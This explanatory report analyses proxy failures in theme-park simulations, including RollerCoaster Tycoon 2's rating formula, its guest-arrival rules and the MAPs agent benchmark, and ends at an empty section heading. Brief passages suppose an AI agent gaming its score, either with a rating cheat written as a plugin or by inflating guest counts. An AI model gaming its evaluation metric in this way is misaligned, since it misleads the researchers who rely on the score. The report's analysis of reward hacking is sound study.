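# Proxy failures in simulated theme parks: when revenue, guest counts and ratings rise while the park declines

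## Goodhart's law and what makes a simulated park healthy

In a theme-park management game, the player builds an amusement park, hires its staff and sets its prices, while the program simulates where each guest goes, what they spend and how happy they are when they leave. One of the best known is RollerCoaster Tycoon, which Chris Sawyer wrote and MicroProse released in 1999. The player tracks the park through a few numbers, such as its revenue, guest count, rating and monetary value. Any of these can become a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the goal it stands for.

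An invented park has ten rides and four mechanics. At the start of the month, 500 guests come each day and spend $12 each, so daily revenue is $6,000. The manager lays off three mechanics and spends their wages on advertising. Thirty days later, 620 guests come each day and daily revenue is $7,440. But the rides' uptime (the share of time they are working) has fallen from 97% to 84%, and the remaining mechanic can no longer keep up with the breakdowns. An owner who looked only at revenue and guest counts would probably give the manager a raise.

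### How the parts of a park feed one another

How long such a park can last depends on how a breakdown today affects arrivals later. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulator built at Skyfall AI to test AI agents, and the simulator's manual gives the rules for this whole loop. The combined capacity of the rides determines how many people consider visiting and how many the park can hold, and a park without rides gets no visitors. The park rating, which summarizes the park's quality, determines how likely each potential visitor is to come in.

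Once inside, guests pay for rides, food and drink until they run out of money or energy. Any ride may break down after a run. A broken ride turns guests away, which makes them unhappy and lowers the rating. Unhappy guests litter more, dirty paths make guests unhappier, and guests may refuse a ride that is too dirty. Janitors and mechanics counter this decline. The cheapest janitors cost $25 a day plus $1 for each cleaning action, and mechanics start at $15 a day.

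MAPs calculates the rating at the start of each day, and some of the manager's actions don't affect it until two days later. A manager who dismisses a janitor therefore sees the saving that day but doesn't see the loss of guests until later in the week.

Other park games have much the same loop. In *How to calculate park rating?*, the player Deurklink worked out from RollerCoaster Tycoon 2's source code that litter, broken rides and unhappy guests lower the park rating, and that a low rating slows new arrivals. *Ride excitement / intensity / nausea*, an anonymous player guide to the same game, adds vandalism, since an unhappy guest who meets a dirty path may start breaking benches and lamps. It also warns that a little overcrowding does no great harm but that more can quickly spiral. *Park Management*, from the makers of the rival game Planet Coaster, similarly advises that happier guests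 spend more and that rides lose their appeal over time, so the player has to keep investing.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes and inflation most closely. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart discussed the British case in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney that was reprinted in a 1984 collection. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In a first-person account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation.

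Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, that once a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". *'Improving ratings'* (1997), where she wrote this, is about the auditing of British universities. Her wording covers exam results and park ratings as well as money, but it is also looser because it leaves open how the measure goes bad.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that make a proxy measure (M) diverge from the goal (G) when someone pushes M upwards.

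In the *regressional* variant, the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise, so choosing a high M favors both a high G and high noise. Suppose an owner tries a hundred park layouts for a month each and keeps the one with the highest takings. That layout is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky month. If quality and luck follow normal distributions of equal spread, then on average half of the winner's lead over the field is luck, and that half will disappear the next month. MAPs has this kind of luck because guests choose partly at random. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues replayed identical sequences of actions ten times, the results differed between replays, and revenue varied more, relative to its average, than cash or park value did. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest, since the layout with the best takings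 is still, on average, better than the rest.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which anyone had observed the relationship between proxy and goal. In MAPs, for example, the park rating rises with the total excitement of the rides but falls if their average intensity strays too far from about 5. Among the cheapest models, the more exciting rides also have intensities closer to 5: the carousel has 1 for both, the Ferris wheel 2 for both, and the roller coaster an excitement of 3 and an intensity of 4. A manager who had built only these would conclude that more exciting rides always improve the rating. The most expensive roller coaster has 10 for both, and in a park full of them the intensity penalty works against the excitement bonus. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal variants to interpolation and extrapolation, and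 treats the extremal one as harder to foresee because the change can be sudden.

Sometimes the manager's own intervention breaks the link between a measure and the goal, a variant Manheim and Garrabrant call *causal*. Guests in RollerCoaster Tycoon 2 normally come because of the rides and the rating, so a crowd is decent evidence of a good park. But Deurklink (2018), in *When and how do guests spawn?*, read the code of OpenRCT2, an open-source re-implementation of the game, and found that advertising campaigns bring in guests through a separate probability that skips the usual checks. A player can therefore raise the guest count by advertising without improving the park.

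The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with aims of its own. An owner might, for example, pay a hired manager according to how many guests the park can attract. According to Deurklink's reading of the code, every roller coaster in a normal scenario raises the game's suggested maximum of guests by a fixed amount for its type, however short or dull it is. The manager's best move would then be to fill the grounds with tiny, cheap coasters. Economists call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people started breeding them. An AI agent whose developer tells it to maximise guest numbers is in much the same position as the manager.

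Real cases often combine these kinds of failure. The failure in the invented park at the start is mostly causal, because advertising keeps the guest count up. It would also have been adversarial if the owner had paid the manager a bonus based on revenue.

### Park health, and how a flow can rise at a stock's expense

Judging whether a proxy has diverged from the goal requires defining the goal, which the games leave partly open. RollerCoaster Tycoon's scenarios set targets, such as a number of guests by a given date, or a certain rating and income. Sawyer, describing the game's appeal in an interview passage that opens *Rollercoaster Tycoon (or, MicroProse's Last Hurrah)* (2025), instead talks of the park as the player's own baby, something to "look after and keep running smoothly". *Park health* here means something close to that idea. It is how well the park could keep serving guests and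 covering its costs under a competent manager, given the present state of its rides, cleanliness, reputation and cash.

Those four things are *stocks*, quantities that build up or run down and carry over from one day to the next. Cash here means cash minus debt, because a loan adds cash without making the park richer. Reputation is how willing future guests are to come, which the game's park rating roughly measures. Daily revenue, wages and new litter are *flows*, which are counted from zero each day. The number of guests in the park is technically a stock, but it turns over so quickly that it behaves like a flow and is little help in predicting how the park will do next month.

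For any stock that needs upkeep, the bookkeeping is simple:

condition tomorrow = condition today − wear + repair

cash tomorrow = cash today + revenue − upkeep − other costs

Cutting a dollar from upkeep immediately leaves the park with a dollar more in cash, but the skipped repairs worsen its condition. Revenue falls only when guests react to that condition. Until then, the park gains cash by letting its facilities deteriorate.

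The prices in the MAPs manual give a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose guests foul the equivalent of five clean tiles a day. That figure is invented, but the rest follows from the manual if each cleaning action restores the listed amount. The cheapest janitor restores 0.028 of a tile per action, so keeping up takes about 179 actions a day and costs about $204, including the $25 wage. Dismissing the janitor for ten days leaves the park with about $2,040 more in cash, but also with fifty tiles' worth of dirt, which will take about $1,790 in cleaning supplies to remove. Once the dirt is removed, the park has saved only the $250 in wages, before counting any loss from guests put off by the dirt. A janitor can perform at most 500 actions a day, so with new dirt still arriving, a rehired one would need nearly six days of uninterrupted cleaning to catch up.

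A manager can save more by neglecting rides. The most expensive MAPs roller coaster carries 22 people at up to $50 each and costs $100 to run, so a full run at the top price earns $1,000. Its listed breakdown rate is 0.04. If that is the chance of a breakdown per run, the ride fails about once in 25 runs. Each repair costs $4,500, which is 4.5% of the building price, so repairs average about $180 per run. A manager who skips them keeps that $180 until the ride breaks down. Near the *horizon*, the day on which play stops and the score is taken, a repair costs more than it brings in. With four full runs left, for example, fixing the coaster costs $4,500 and brings in $4,000. For a cheap carousel, the same arithmetic gives about one cent of wear per run, so neglecting it saves almost nothing.

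In RollerCoaster Tycoon 2, the damage is harder to undo. Each ride has a reliability figure that falls as the ride ages. When flp asked whether frequent inspections help (*effect of short inspection cycle*, 2017), another player answered that a mechanic's visit restores up to 25% of the lost reliability. A ride that has dropped 40 points regains ten at most. Longer gaps between inspections require fewer mechanics, and a third player recommended them to save money.

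Running down a stock can be good management. One reply to flp pointed out that small flat rides are cheap, and that it makes sense to replace a broken two-year-old one with a new one, for which the park can also charge more. A manager who neglects such a ride in its last months, and already has the money to replace it, does the park no harm. Park health therefore refers to what the whole park could go on doing, and a fall in one of the four stocks is only a reason to look at the others.

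### Telling proxy failure from poor play

Goodhart and Strathern both describe a measure that stops being informative. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal under optimisation. None of these accounts requires performance on the goal to get worse. If advertising inflates the guest count, the count is a bad guide to the park's quality even if the park has not declined.

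The rest of this report uses a stricter test, in which a *proxy failure* is a case where optimising the proxy raises it while the goal gets worse. Both changes must be measured against a baseline, because rides wear out under every manager and almost any manager can attract more guests to a new park. The fair baseline is the same park over the same days, run sensibly by someone who isn't optimising the proxy.

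*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction mathematically, starting from the same equation, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, only a weak form of the law holds. If extreme discrepancies are common enough (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), a strong form holds, in which a higher measure goes with a *lower* goal among the highest values of the measure. A park game in which neglect is profitable somewhat resembles the second case, since the parks with the highest monthly revenue would include many neglected ones.

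*Poor play*, the result of bad planning or missing knowledge, differs from proxy failure because it hurts the park and its takings together. For example, a manager might spend everything on a roller coaster, have no money left to stock the food shops and go broke. Better planning would cure poor play but might make a proxy failure worse, because a more skilful manager finds more ways to raise takings by neglecting upkeep. The best AI model that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested in 2025 reached less than a tenth of the expert human score in MAPs. A score that low is evidence of poor play, though proxy failure may also have occurred.

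Games are a good place to look for the difference. The owner of a real amusement park sees the takings every evening but may learn about a worn bearing only when it fails. Researchers can read a game's rules, in OpenRCT2's source code or the MAPs manual, so they can often calculate how much a neglected park will earn before anybody plays. They can also repeat runs, which helps to separate the effects of a manager's choices from luck in which guests arrive. MAPs reports the condition of attractions and staff as text along with the profit, so a researcher can compare the number of broken rides on any day with that day's takings.

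## The park rating in RollerCoaster Tycoon 2

RollerCoaster Tycoon 2 rates each park from 0 to 999 and shows the rating as a green bar at the bottom of the screen. Many scenarios require a minimum rating alongside their main goal. The game never explains how it calculates the rating, so players had to experiment. One player, Fossil, changed the guests' starting happiness in the scenario designer, saw the opening rating change with it, and concluded in *Park Rating* that the rating is based on happiness. That was a reasonable conclusion to draw from new parks, which have little litter and no history of breakdowns, but several other things also affect the rating in older parks.

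### The formula

Deurklink's *Guide*, which describes version 0.1.2 of OpenRCT2, gives the whole park rating calculation. Every park starts with 1,150 points, or 1,050 if the scenario uses the harder setting. Eight terms then change the total.

| Term | How the game calculates it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Guests in the park | guests ÷ 13 (counting at most 2,000 guests), minus 150 | −150 to +3 |
| Happy guests | 2 × (300 × share of guests who are happy, at most 250), minus 500 | −500 to 0 |
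| Lost guests | −7 for each one beyond 25 who is trying to leave and can't find the exit | no lower limit |
| Ride uptime | −2 for each percentage point of average downtime | −200 to 0 |
| Average of the rides | a penalty for straying from an excitement of 3.68 and an intensity of 5.20 | −100 to 0 |
| Total of the rides | a penalty until total excitement and total intensity both reach 80 | −200 to 0 |
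| Litter | −4 for each piece | −600 to 0 |
| Deaths | −25 for each drowning, and −200 for each crashed vehicle with guests aboard while the penalty is below 500 | −1,000 to 0 |

Finally, the game turns any result below 0 into 0 and any result above 999 into 999.

A guest counts as happy if their happiness is above 50%, so a guest at 51% counts as much toward the rating as a delighted one. The penalty disappears once about 83% of guests are happy. In a park of 2,000 guests, 333 can be miserable without triggering the penalty. Below 83%, each additional percentage point of unhappy guests lowers the rating by six points.

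The total and average terms for excitement and intensity create conflicting incentives. The total term favors building more rides, and a park whose rides have the preferred average excitement needs 22 of them to avoid the penalty. But once a park's average excitement exceeds 3.68, the average term discourages replacing a dull ride with a superb one, because doing so moves the average further from the target. The cap of 100 points keeps this effect small. According to Basssiiie's *OpenRCT2-ParkRatingInspector*, a plugin that shows how much each term lowers a park's rating, the original game leaves food and drink stalls out of both calculations.

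*Ride excitement / intensity / nausea* calls happiness the biggest factor in the rating. That is probably true of most parks, although litter and deaths can subtract more points. Litter is the easiest factor to change. Clearing 50 pieces of old litter adds 200 points, as much as taking every ride from permanently broken to permanently working. A manager who wanted to raise a poor rating as cheaply as possible would therefore hire handymen (the game's cleaners) before mechanics, even if the rides were in worse condition than the paths.

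The guide dates from 2018, and OpenRCT2 has changed a good deal since. OpenRCT2's *Changelog* records no change to these weights between March 2021 and January 2026, but it does record several fixes to the quantities in the formula. Version 0.3.5, in November 2021, fixed the exemption for litter that guests have only just dropped, which didn't work properly in the original game. Until version 0.4.2, in October 2022, the rating fell to 0 in parks with more than about 32,000 guests, or with a ride total above that figure, so a player who kept improving a huge park could go from the best possible rating to the worst.

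Another fix affects the happiness term. For some time, hunger, thirst, tiredness and the need for a toilet did not lower guests' happiness in OpenRCT2 as they should have. Version 0.4.31, released in February 2026, corrected this (OpenRCT2, 2026). In the affected versions, a park with too few food stalls and toilets could keep a better rating than it would now, although the formula is the same. Ratings from different versions are therefore not strictly comparable. The package tracker for Debian Linux already listed version 0.5.7 in November 2026, so anyone running an experiment should check the calculation in the version they use.

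### Slack above the cap

An ordinary park with 2,000 guests and no penalties scores 1,150 + 3 = 1,153, but the game displays 999. The park can therefore lose 154 points without moving the green bar.

Average uptime could fall to 23% with the rating still at 999, since each percentage point of downtime deducts two points. Alternatively, the paths could hold 38 pieces of litter, which would deduct 152 points. How far the park can decline before the rating drops depends on the number of guests. Each limit assumes that nothing else is wrong with the park.

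| Setting | Guests | Points before the cap | Lowest uptime at 999 | Most litter at 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 1,038 | 81% | 9 pieces |
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1,076 | 62% | 19 pieces |
| Ordinary | 2,000 | 1,153 | 23% | 38 pieces |
| Harder | 2,000 | 1,053 | 73% | 13 pieces |

The rating bar is least informative for big, busy parks, which also have the most to maintain. The harder setting removes most of the slack, and a park on that setting needs at least 1,287 guests to reach 999.

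Averaging uptime over all rides can also hide the loss of a park's main attractions, because a broken roller coaster counts no more than a broken carousel. Suppose a park has twenty rides and its four big coasters never run, while the other sixteen never stop. Average uptime is 80%, which brings a 40-point deduction, but the displayed rating is still 999. The coasters also still count toward the excitement and intensity totals, which include every ride whether or not it is working. If all twenty rides were broken and the guests stayed content, the rating would be 953.

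The uptime figures above assume that guests stay happy, but in practice happiness would fall long before uptime reached 23%. How far it would fall depends on the park, but the formula determines how far it can fall without lowering the rating. With perfect uptime and clean paths, a park of 2,000 guests keeps its 999 rating as long as 1,154 are happy, so 846 can be unhappy. At 60% uptime, the downtime uses up 80 points of slack and the park needs 1,420 happy guests. A manager could lose two-fifths of all ride time and leave 580 guests unhappy before the rating fell. That seems much more achievable than 23% uptime, and the park would still be badly run.

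Whether a player benefits from this slack depends on their goal. A player who cares only about the rating gains nothing by cutting repairs, but has no reason to do better either, since the display can't go above 999. A player who wants money and has to keep the rating above some level saves money on every repair they can skip without moving the rating bar. Scenarios often use the rating this way, as a minimum the player must maintain while pursuing another goal.

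A lower minimum rating leaves much more room for decline. If a scenario requires 600, for example, an ordinary park with 2,000 guests has 553 points to spare. A park with working rides and clean paths but no happy guests would pass with 653, and one with happy guests but no working rides and 88 pieces of litter would pass with 601. Neither park could last long in that state, but either could pass a scenario that checks the rating on a particular date.

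### Whether drowning unhappy guests pays

The happiness term depends on the share of guests who are happy, so a player can raise it either by making guests happier or by removing unhappy ones. The game lets players pick guests up and put them down elsewhere, including in a lake, where they can drown. Each drowning lowers the rating by 25 points, but the total penalty for deaths is capped at 1,000 and fades with time. A player might therefore be able to raise the rating by drowning unhappy guests and waiting for the penalty to fade.

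In a park with 2,000 guests, 800 of them happy, and nothing else wrong, the happiness term subtracts 260 points and the rating is 893. Drowning one unhappy guest adds about 0.12 points by raising the happy share, but having one fewer guest removes about 0.08. The death itself subtracts 25 points, so the rating falls by almost 25 overall. A drowning immediately raises the rating only in an almost empty park. With ten guests, six of them happy, drowning one unhappy guest adds 40 points to the happiness term, for a net gain of 15.

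Drowning people in large numbers works differently because the penalty stops growing at 1,000, which it reaches with the fortieth death. To make the 800 happy guests 83% of the crowd, the player must drown 1,040 of the others, which lowers the rating from 893 to 73. If nothing else changes by the time the penalty has faded completely, the sum recovers to 1,073 and the bar shows 999.

So the formula does allow a gain of 106 points in the long run, but it's hard to see how a player could get it. At a rating of 73, the park would attract few new guests after losing more than half of those it had. Whatever made 1,200 people unhappy would also still be there for the next arrivals. A better option is to pick up the unhappy guests who already want to go home and carry them to the exit, which doesn't lower the rating.

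The slack that hides litter and breakdowns also hides a few deaths. Six drownings subtract 150 points, so an otherwise faultless ordinary park with 2,000 guests could have six people drown and still show 999. As the penalty fades, more could drown without lowering the displayed rating. Crashes are harder to hide, because the first vehicle to crash with guests aboard subtracts 200 points and lowers the same park's rating to 953. But three crashes in quick succession bring the penalty to 600, and a fourth adds nothing until the penalty has fallen below 500 again.

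The fading is faster in parks that don't use money, but the *Guide* doesn't explain why. In a reply, the player Krutonium suggested that it prevents one accident from ending the game. A park without money closes if its rating stays too low for too long, whereas a park with money only has a period of poor business. If that's right, the designers weakened the rating as a record of safety to make it a fairer condition for losing, a kind of compromise that is often made when one number serves several purposes.

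### Lost guests and the blocked exit

Up to 25 guests can be lost on their way out without affecting the rating. Each additional lost guest lowers the rating by seven points, and this penalty is the only term in the formula with no limit. In an ordinary park with 2,000 guests and no other penalties, 190 lost guests bring the rating to 0.

Deurklink guesses that the designers added the penalty to stop players from blocking the exit with a banner, which can bar guests from a path. Blocking the exit is an obvious trick in a scenario that counts the guests in the park, because guests who can't leave still count. The rating's other terms would do little to discourage it. Trapped guests eventually become unhappy, but the happiness penalty stops at 500, and a larger crowd adds a few points.

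If the guess is correct, the designers added the lost-guest penalty to repair a proxy. Players could inflate the guest count by holding people captive, so the designers made the rating, which the same scenarios often check, fall when players do this. The repair is fairly good because the penalty has no limit. A player can't accept the maximum loss and go on trapping people, as they could go on ignoring litter after the 150th piece.

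A player can still raise the guest count slightly by trapping guests, because the penalty exempts the first 25 lost guests who are trying to leave, however long they stay. At 2,000 guests, the slack in the rating covers another 22, so a park can hold 47 trapped guests and still be rated 999. Their unhappiness doesn't have to lower the rating either, as long as the park has no more than 286 other unhappy guests. These 47 add a little over 2% to the guest count, which matters only if the player is just short of a target. Lost guests who wander about without finding the rides they want don't count toward the penalty until they give up and try to leave.

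The allowance probably exists because guests in this game get lost by themselves, and a penalty from the first lost guest would punish players for the program's poor pathfinding. Players are sometimes penalized for it anyway. In *Park Rating Plummet Bug*, a thread on the gaming platform Steam, a player describes a park in the Six Flags Belgium scenario whose rating fell from 999 to about 768 in August of the first year and below 400 in September. The paths were clean, mechanics inspected the rides every ten minutes, and no warnings appeared. In April 2019 TheWaxyCactus explained that guests who wanted to go home were lingering at the back of the park. The rating returned to 999 once the player had moved as many of them as possible to the exit. TheWaxyCactus later blamed the lake in the middle of the park, because guests didn't understand that they had to walk around it.

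If that park had about 2,000 guests and no other problems, pushing the rating below 400 would have taken about 133 lost guests, or fewer if unhappiness contributed. The penalty was a false alarm as a test for cheating, because the player hadn't blocked anything, but it did reflect how guests were faring, since well over a hundred may have been stuck behind a lake. Carrying them to the exit restored the rating without changing the layout that had trapped them, so a player who repeated this every few months could keep the rating bar full without ever building a better path.

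### What the formula leaves out

None of the eight terms involves cash, debt or the age of the rides. Two parks with the same guests, rides and paths have the same rating even if one has $50,000 in the bank and the other owes $50,000, until the second can no longer pay its staff. A manager can therefore raise the rating by borrowing to hire handymen and mechanics, and the loan itself won't lower it. The game does count cash, debt and ride age elsewhere. According to *Ride excitement / intensity / nausea*, a ride adds less to park value as it gets older, and company value is park value plus cash minus the loan.

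A ride's age eventually affects the park rating through breakdowns. But the rating counts only past downtime, so an old ride that has been lucky this month scores as well as a new one. Since version 0.4.30, released in January 2026, renewing or refurbishing a ride in OpenRCT2 has also reset its recorded downtime. This seems sensible, because the old ride's breakdowns are a poor guide to the renewed ride's reliability. However, it also lets a player with money improve the uptime term immediately, before there is any evidence that the ride runs better.

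A player can raise the rating even more quickly with a cheat in OpenRCT2 that fixes it at any chosen value. Plugins have been able to use this cheat since August 2025. A researcher who scores an AI agent on park rating and lets it write plugins would need to block that function, or the agent could get the maximum score without changing the park.

The rating in the original Planet Coaster, from 2016, does depend partly on money. It includes a "park balance bonus", which players understand to be based on the ratio of spending on scenery to spending on rides. The bonus is highest when the two are equal, which players report is difficult to achieve while making a profit.

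RollerCoaster Tycoon 2's park rating counts litter and broken rides, which guests experience, but its scenery bonus depends on what the owner has paid. If the players' account is right, a heap of expensive ornaments would improve the balance between spending on scenery and rides as much as a well-planned garden of the same price. A park with $80,000 of rides and $40,000 of scenery could reach the ideal ratio by buying another $40,000 of scenery or by demolishing half its rides. Either would earn the same bonus, though demolishing rides probably wouldn't raise the total rating, because it would hurt other parts of it, including one for the rides themselves.

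In RollerCoaster Tycoon 2, a large crowd can make up for dirty paths, point for point. The park rating in Planet Coaster 2, according to the official Planet Coaster guide, summarises the quality of the attractions, the scenery, the number of unique attractions and the park's reputation with guests, and the lowest of these has the biggest effect. This makes it harder for a manager who neglects guests to compensate by adding scenery.

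However, it doesn't help with anything missing from the list of scores. In Planet Coaster 2, a ride that mechanics service too rarely loses condition that only a refurbishment can restore. Neither ride condition nor the park's debt is one of the four scores. Worn rides can lower the rating once guests notice and the park's reputation suffers, but until then a five-star park may need expensive repairs.

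## Guest-count goals in RollerCoaster Tycoon

In Forest Frontiers, the first scenario in RollerCoaster Tycoon, the player has eight months to build a park in an empty clearing. According to a walkthrough on the game-tips site Cheatbook, the park must have at least 250 guests and a rating of at least 600 at the end of October in the first year. Many later scenarios set the same two conditions but require more guests. In StrategyWiki's list for the first expansion pack, for example, Barony Bridge requires 1,200 guests and Three Monkeys Park 1,400, each with a rating of 600 by the end of October in the third year.

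The game checks the guest count on one date, so earlier counts don't affect the result. If the target is 250 guests at the end of October, a park with 250 on that date passes even if it had only 100 all summer. Reaching the target early doesn't end the scenario. Najica (2018), in *Clear a scenario when goal is reached?*, asked how to finish as soon as the target was met, and another player answered that not even a cheat would do it. The game's calendar goes straight from October to March, so passing doesn't guarantee that the park will still have its guests in spring.

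Francis (2024), in *RollerCoaster Tycoon (the original)*, calls getting 250 guests "a cakewalk" and says keeping them is the bigger challenge. Forest Frontiers is a weak test of upkeep because it ends before much litter builds up or many rides break down. Francis finds that a player can therefore finish it with the minimum number of staff.

### How the game generates guests

Deurklink's March 2018 *Guide*, based on OpenRCT2's code, explains how the game generates guests. The code reproduces RollerCoaster Tycoon 2, and the first game may differ in places.

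The game first calculates a *suggested guest maximum*, which players call the soft guest cap. Each type of ride adds a fixed number, such as 100 for a corkscrew coaster and 120 for a giga coaster. A programmer quotes this code in the discussion of *Expose suggestedGuestMaximum via a hook* (Harry-Hopkinson, 2024), a proposed change to OpenRCT2. Rides that are closed, broken down or crashed add nothing, but the game repeats the calculation about every 13 seconds, so a ride counts in full again almost as soon as a mechanic fixes it.

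Next, the game calculates the rides' value for money by subtracting each ride's price from what it is worth to guests and adding up the results. It later compares the total with the park's entrance fee.

The third step sets the probability that a guest arrives:

arrival value = 50 + (park rating − 200), with the part in brackets held between 0 and 650

The game divides this value by four if the number of guests in the park and on their way to it exceeds the suggested maximum. It divides by four again if the entrance fee is too high for the rides on offer, and once more if the fee is far too high. Each good award the park holds raises the value by a quarter, and each bad one lowers it by a quarter. The award for the most dazzling color scheme is one of the easiest to win, and Deurklink recommends painting every ride a bright color such as purple or pink to get it. This award brings in nearly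 as many extra guests as raising the rating from 700 to 850.

Finally, on every tick (one step of the simulation), the game draws a random number from 0 to 65,535 and creates a guest if the number is below the arrival value. A month lasts 16,384 ticks, so the expected number of arrivals per month is a quarter of the arrival value.

| Park rating | Arrival value | Arrivals per month, below the guest maximum | Arrivals per month, above it |
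|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 13 | 3 |
| 600 | 450 | 113 | 28 |
| 850 | 700 | 175 | 44 |
| 999 | 700 | 175 | 44 |

Raising the rating from 850 to 999 brings in no additional guests. A park's points can also total more than the rating's cap, so the park can lose some before its rating falls. As a result of both, an otherwise faultless ordinary park with 2,000 guests can lose 303 points, the equivalent of 75 pieces of litter, before arrivals slow.

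When a park's guest count is steady, it equals the arrivals per month multiplied by the average stay in months. *Guest generation algorithm changed cant finish scenario without advertising anymore* (FrankD, 2023) describes a park with 26 rides, a rating of 999 and a suggested maximum of 1,674, but only about 750 guests. About four months of play earlier, in October of the second year, the park had five fewer rides but 855 guests, about 100 more.

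Another player, jensj12, compared the code with version 0.1.0 and found no change beyond tidying. In jensj12's view, the guests were running out of cash, getting sad and leaving. FrankD objected that guests in an older park had the same complaint, but that park had stayed full. The players never settled the matter in the thread.

A player can also lengthen the average stay without improving the visit. Francis describes queues as "guest storage", because people standing in line are still in the park. Long waits make guests unhappy, but an entertainer posted in the queue resets the countdown before they complain.

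### Advertising before the deadline

Advertising campaigns have their own arrival values, and the game draws separate random numbers for them without first checking the park rating, the suggested maximum or the entrance fee. Advertising the park is worth 250 points, vouchers for free food or drink 200, and vouchers for free entry 400. The game divides a voucher's value by eight if the entry or ride it discounts is already very cheap.

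The six campaigns that Deurklink lists add up to 1,550 points, although the guide gives the total as 1,450. At 1,550, they would bring about 388 guests a month, more than twice as many as the best possible rating would bring. Running all six for only the last week of October would bring about 97 guests, over a third of the Forest Frontiers target.

The effect fades once the campaigns end. If the burst has pushed the park above its suggested maximum, ordinary arrivals stay at a quarter of their usual rate until enough guests have left, so some of October's gain is offset by fewer arrivals in spring. The park has also spent money on the campaigns, and the extra guests share the same paths and queues until the numbers fall.

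### Two managers who reach 250

Suppose two managers each run a park with 180 guests, a suggested maximum of 180 and a rating of 850 on 1 October. Each month, 40% of the guests who were in the park at the start leave by the end. The arrival rates below come from the game's rules, while the starting position, prices, spending and departures are invented.

The first manager opens a corkscrew coaster for $5,000, which raises the suggested maximum to 280 guests. The second spends $1,600 on four weeks of park advertising and free-food vouchers, which together bring 112 guests.

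| Date | Guests, with the new coaster | Guests, with the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 180 | 180 |
| 31 October | 280 | 264 |
| 31 March | 280 | 202 |
| 30 April | 280 | 180 |

Both managers meet the guest-count goal in October. Two months of play later, one park has 100 more guests than it started with and the other has none.

If each guest brings in $15 a month after running costs, the manager who built the coaster is still about $1,240 behind the advertiser in cash at the end of April and only overtakes during May. An owner who checked both the guest count and the bank balance in October might well have preferred the advertiser.

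However, the advertiser hasn't necessarily harmed the park. By the end of April, the campaign has brought in about $1,590 from extra guests, which almost covers its cost. The park ends up about where it would have been without the campaign, so although the October count is misleading, this is hardly a proxy failure under the stricter test used here. It would become one if the manager paid for the campaign by dismissing mechanics and the rides deteriorated.

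### What the minimum rating blocks

The second condition, a rating of at least 600, is meant to rule out parks full of unhappy guests, and it sometimes does. In the thread *Comparison of rct rct2 openrct2*, a player compared Three Monkeys Park in the first two games after three years, with the same rides and shops. The first game's version had 2,089 guests and a rating of 999, with 19 guests complaining of crowding. The second game's version had 2,071 guests and a rating of 580, with 212 complaining. Both are far above the target of 1,400 guests, but the second would fail on its rating. This is one player's comparison of two different programs, so it can't show what caused the crowding, but it does show that parks with nearly equal guest counts can have very different ratings and levels of complaint.

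The minimum park rating also blocks some shortcuts. Trapping many guests lowers the rating through the penalty for lost guests, and a fatal crash lowers it by 200 points. Francis warns that if one of the dangerous coasters in the Diamond Heights scenario crashes in October, the last month, a new player won't have time to recover the rating. A cautious player might close those coasters for the month and advertise to keep the guest count up.

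There is more room for neglect. Under the rating formula for RollerCoaster Tycoon 2, an ordinary park with 250 guests has 1,019 points before any other penalties. If its rides are so few and so badly matched that it loses the full 300 points for them, it is still 119 points above 600. Average uptime could then fall to 41%, or 91 guests could be unhappy, and the park would still pass as long as nothing else was wrong. The invented park that laid off three of its four mechanics would have lost only 26 points from its drop in uptime.

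The importance of the minimum rating depends on how the player attracts guests. A player who relies on rides has a reason to keep the rating near 850, because guests arrive more slowly below that. Campaigns bring the same number of guests at any rating, so a player who relies on them only needs to meet the minimum of 600. Neither condition counts cash or debt, so the player can also borrow to pay for the campaigns.

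Some goals in RollerCoaster Tycoon 2 apply the rating threshold throughout the game. A player in *Scenario Objectives*, a thread on the fan site CoasterBuzz, complained that the park would be shut down if its rating didn't stay above 700. Benjamind (2017) asked about the same rule in *Custom scenario rating requirement* and was advised to choose "Build 5 coasters" or "Have fun!" as the goal instead. A standing minimum prevents players from letting the park deteriorate for most of the game and cleaning up just before the deadline, but it doesn't discourage advertising.

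The harder setting for guest generation addresses a different shortcut, filling the park with tiny coasters. Basic ride bonuses can add at most 1,000 to the suggested maximum, and only tracked rides at least 600 meters long with an excitement of at least 6 earn more. Fifteen long, exciting coasters give a maximum of 4,000, compared with 1,000 for fifteen short corkscrew coasters. If the park is over its maximum, ordinary arrivals fall to a sixteenth of the usual rate, and they stop once it is more than 150 guests over. Campaigns bypass these limits too, so the setting makes advertising more valuable relative to the alternatives.

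### A fair puzzle

Advertising in October seems fair. The player knows the rules, the campaigns cost money, and timing them takes some skill. OpenRCT2's *Getting Started* describes the scenarios as parks "designed to challenge your management skills", and a deadline is a reasonable way to do that. For a player who only wants to complete Forest Frontiers, the goal is to have 250 guests at the end of October, so the guest count isn't a proxy for anything else.

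The guest count becomes a proxy when someone treats a completed scenario as evidence that the player can run a park well. Nayuki's *RollerCoaster Tycoon saved games* offers parks saved one or two days before the game checks the goal. Anyone can load one, wait less than a minute and win under the game's rules without having managed the park. Nayuki points out that the player can then demolish everything.

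Checking the guest count again at the end of April would distinguish the two invented managers, unless the second expected the check and ran another campaign that month. According to Francis, serious players already advertise all the time. This may be good management if the extra guests spend more than the campaigns cost.

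## Revenue and park value in RollerCoaster Tycoon 2

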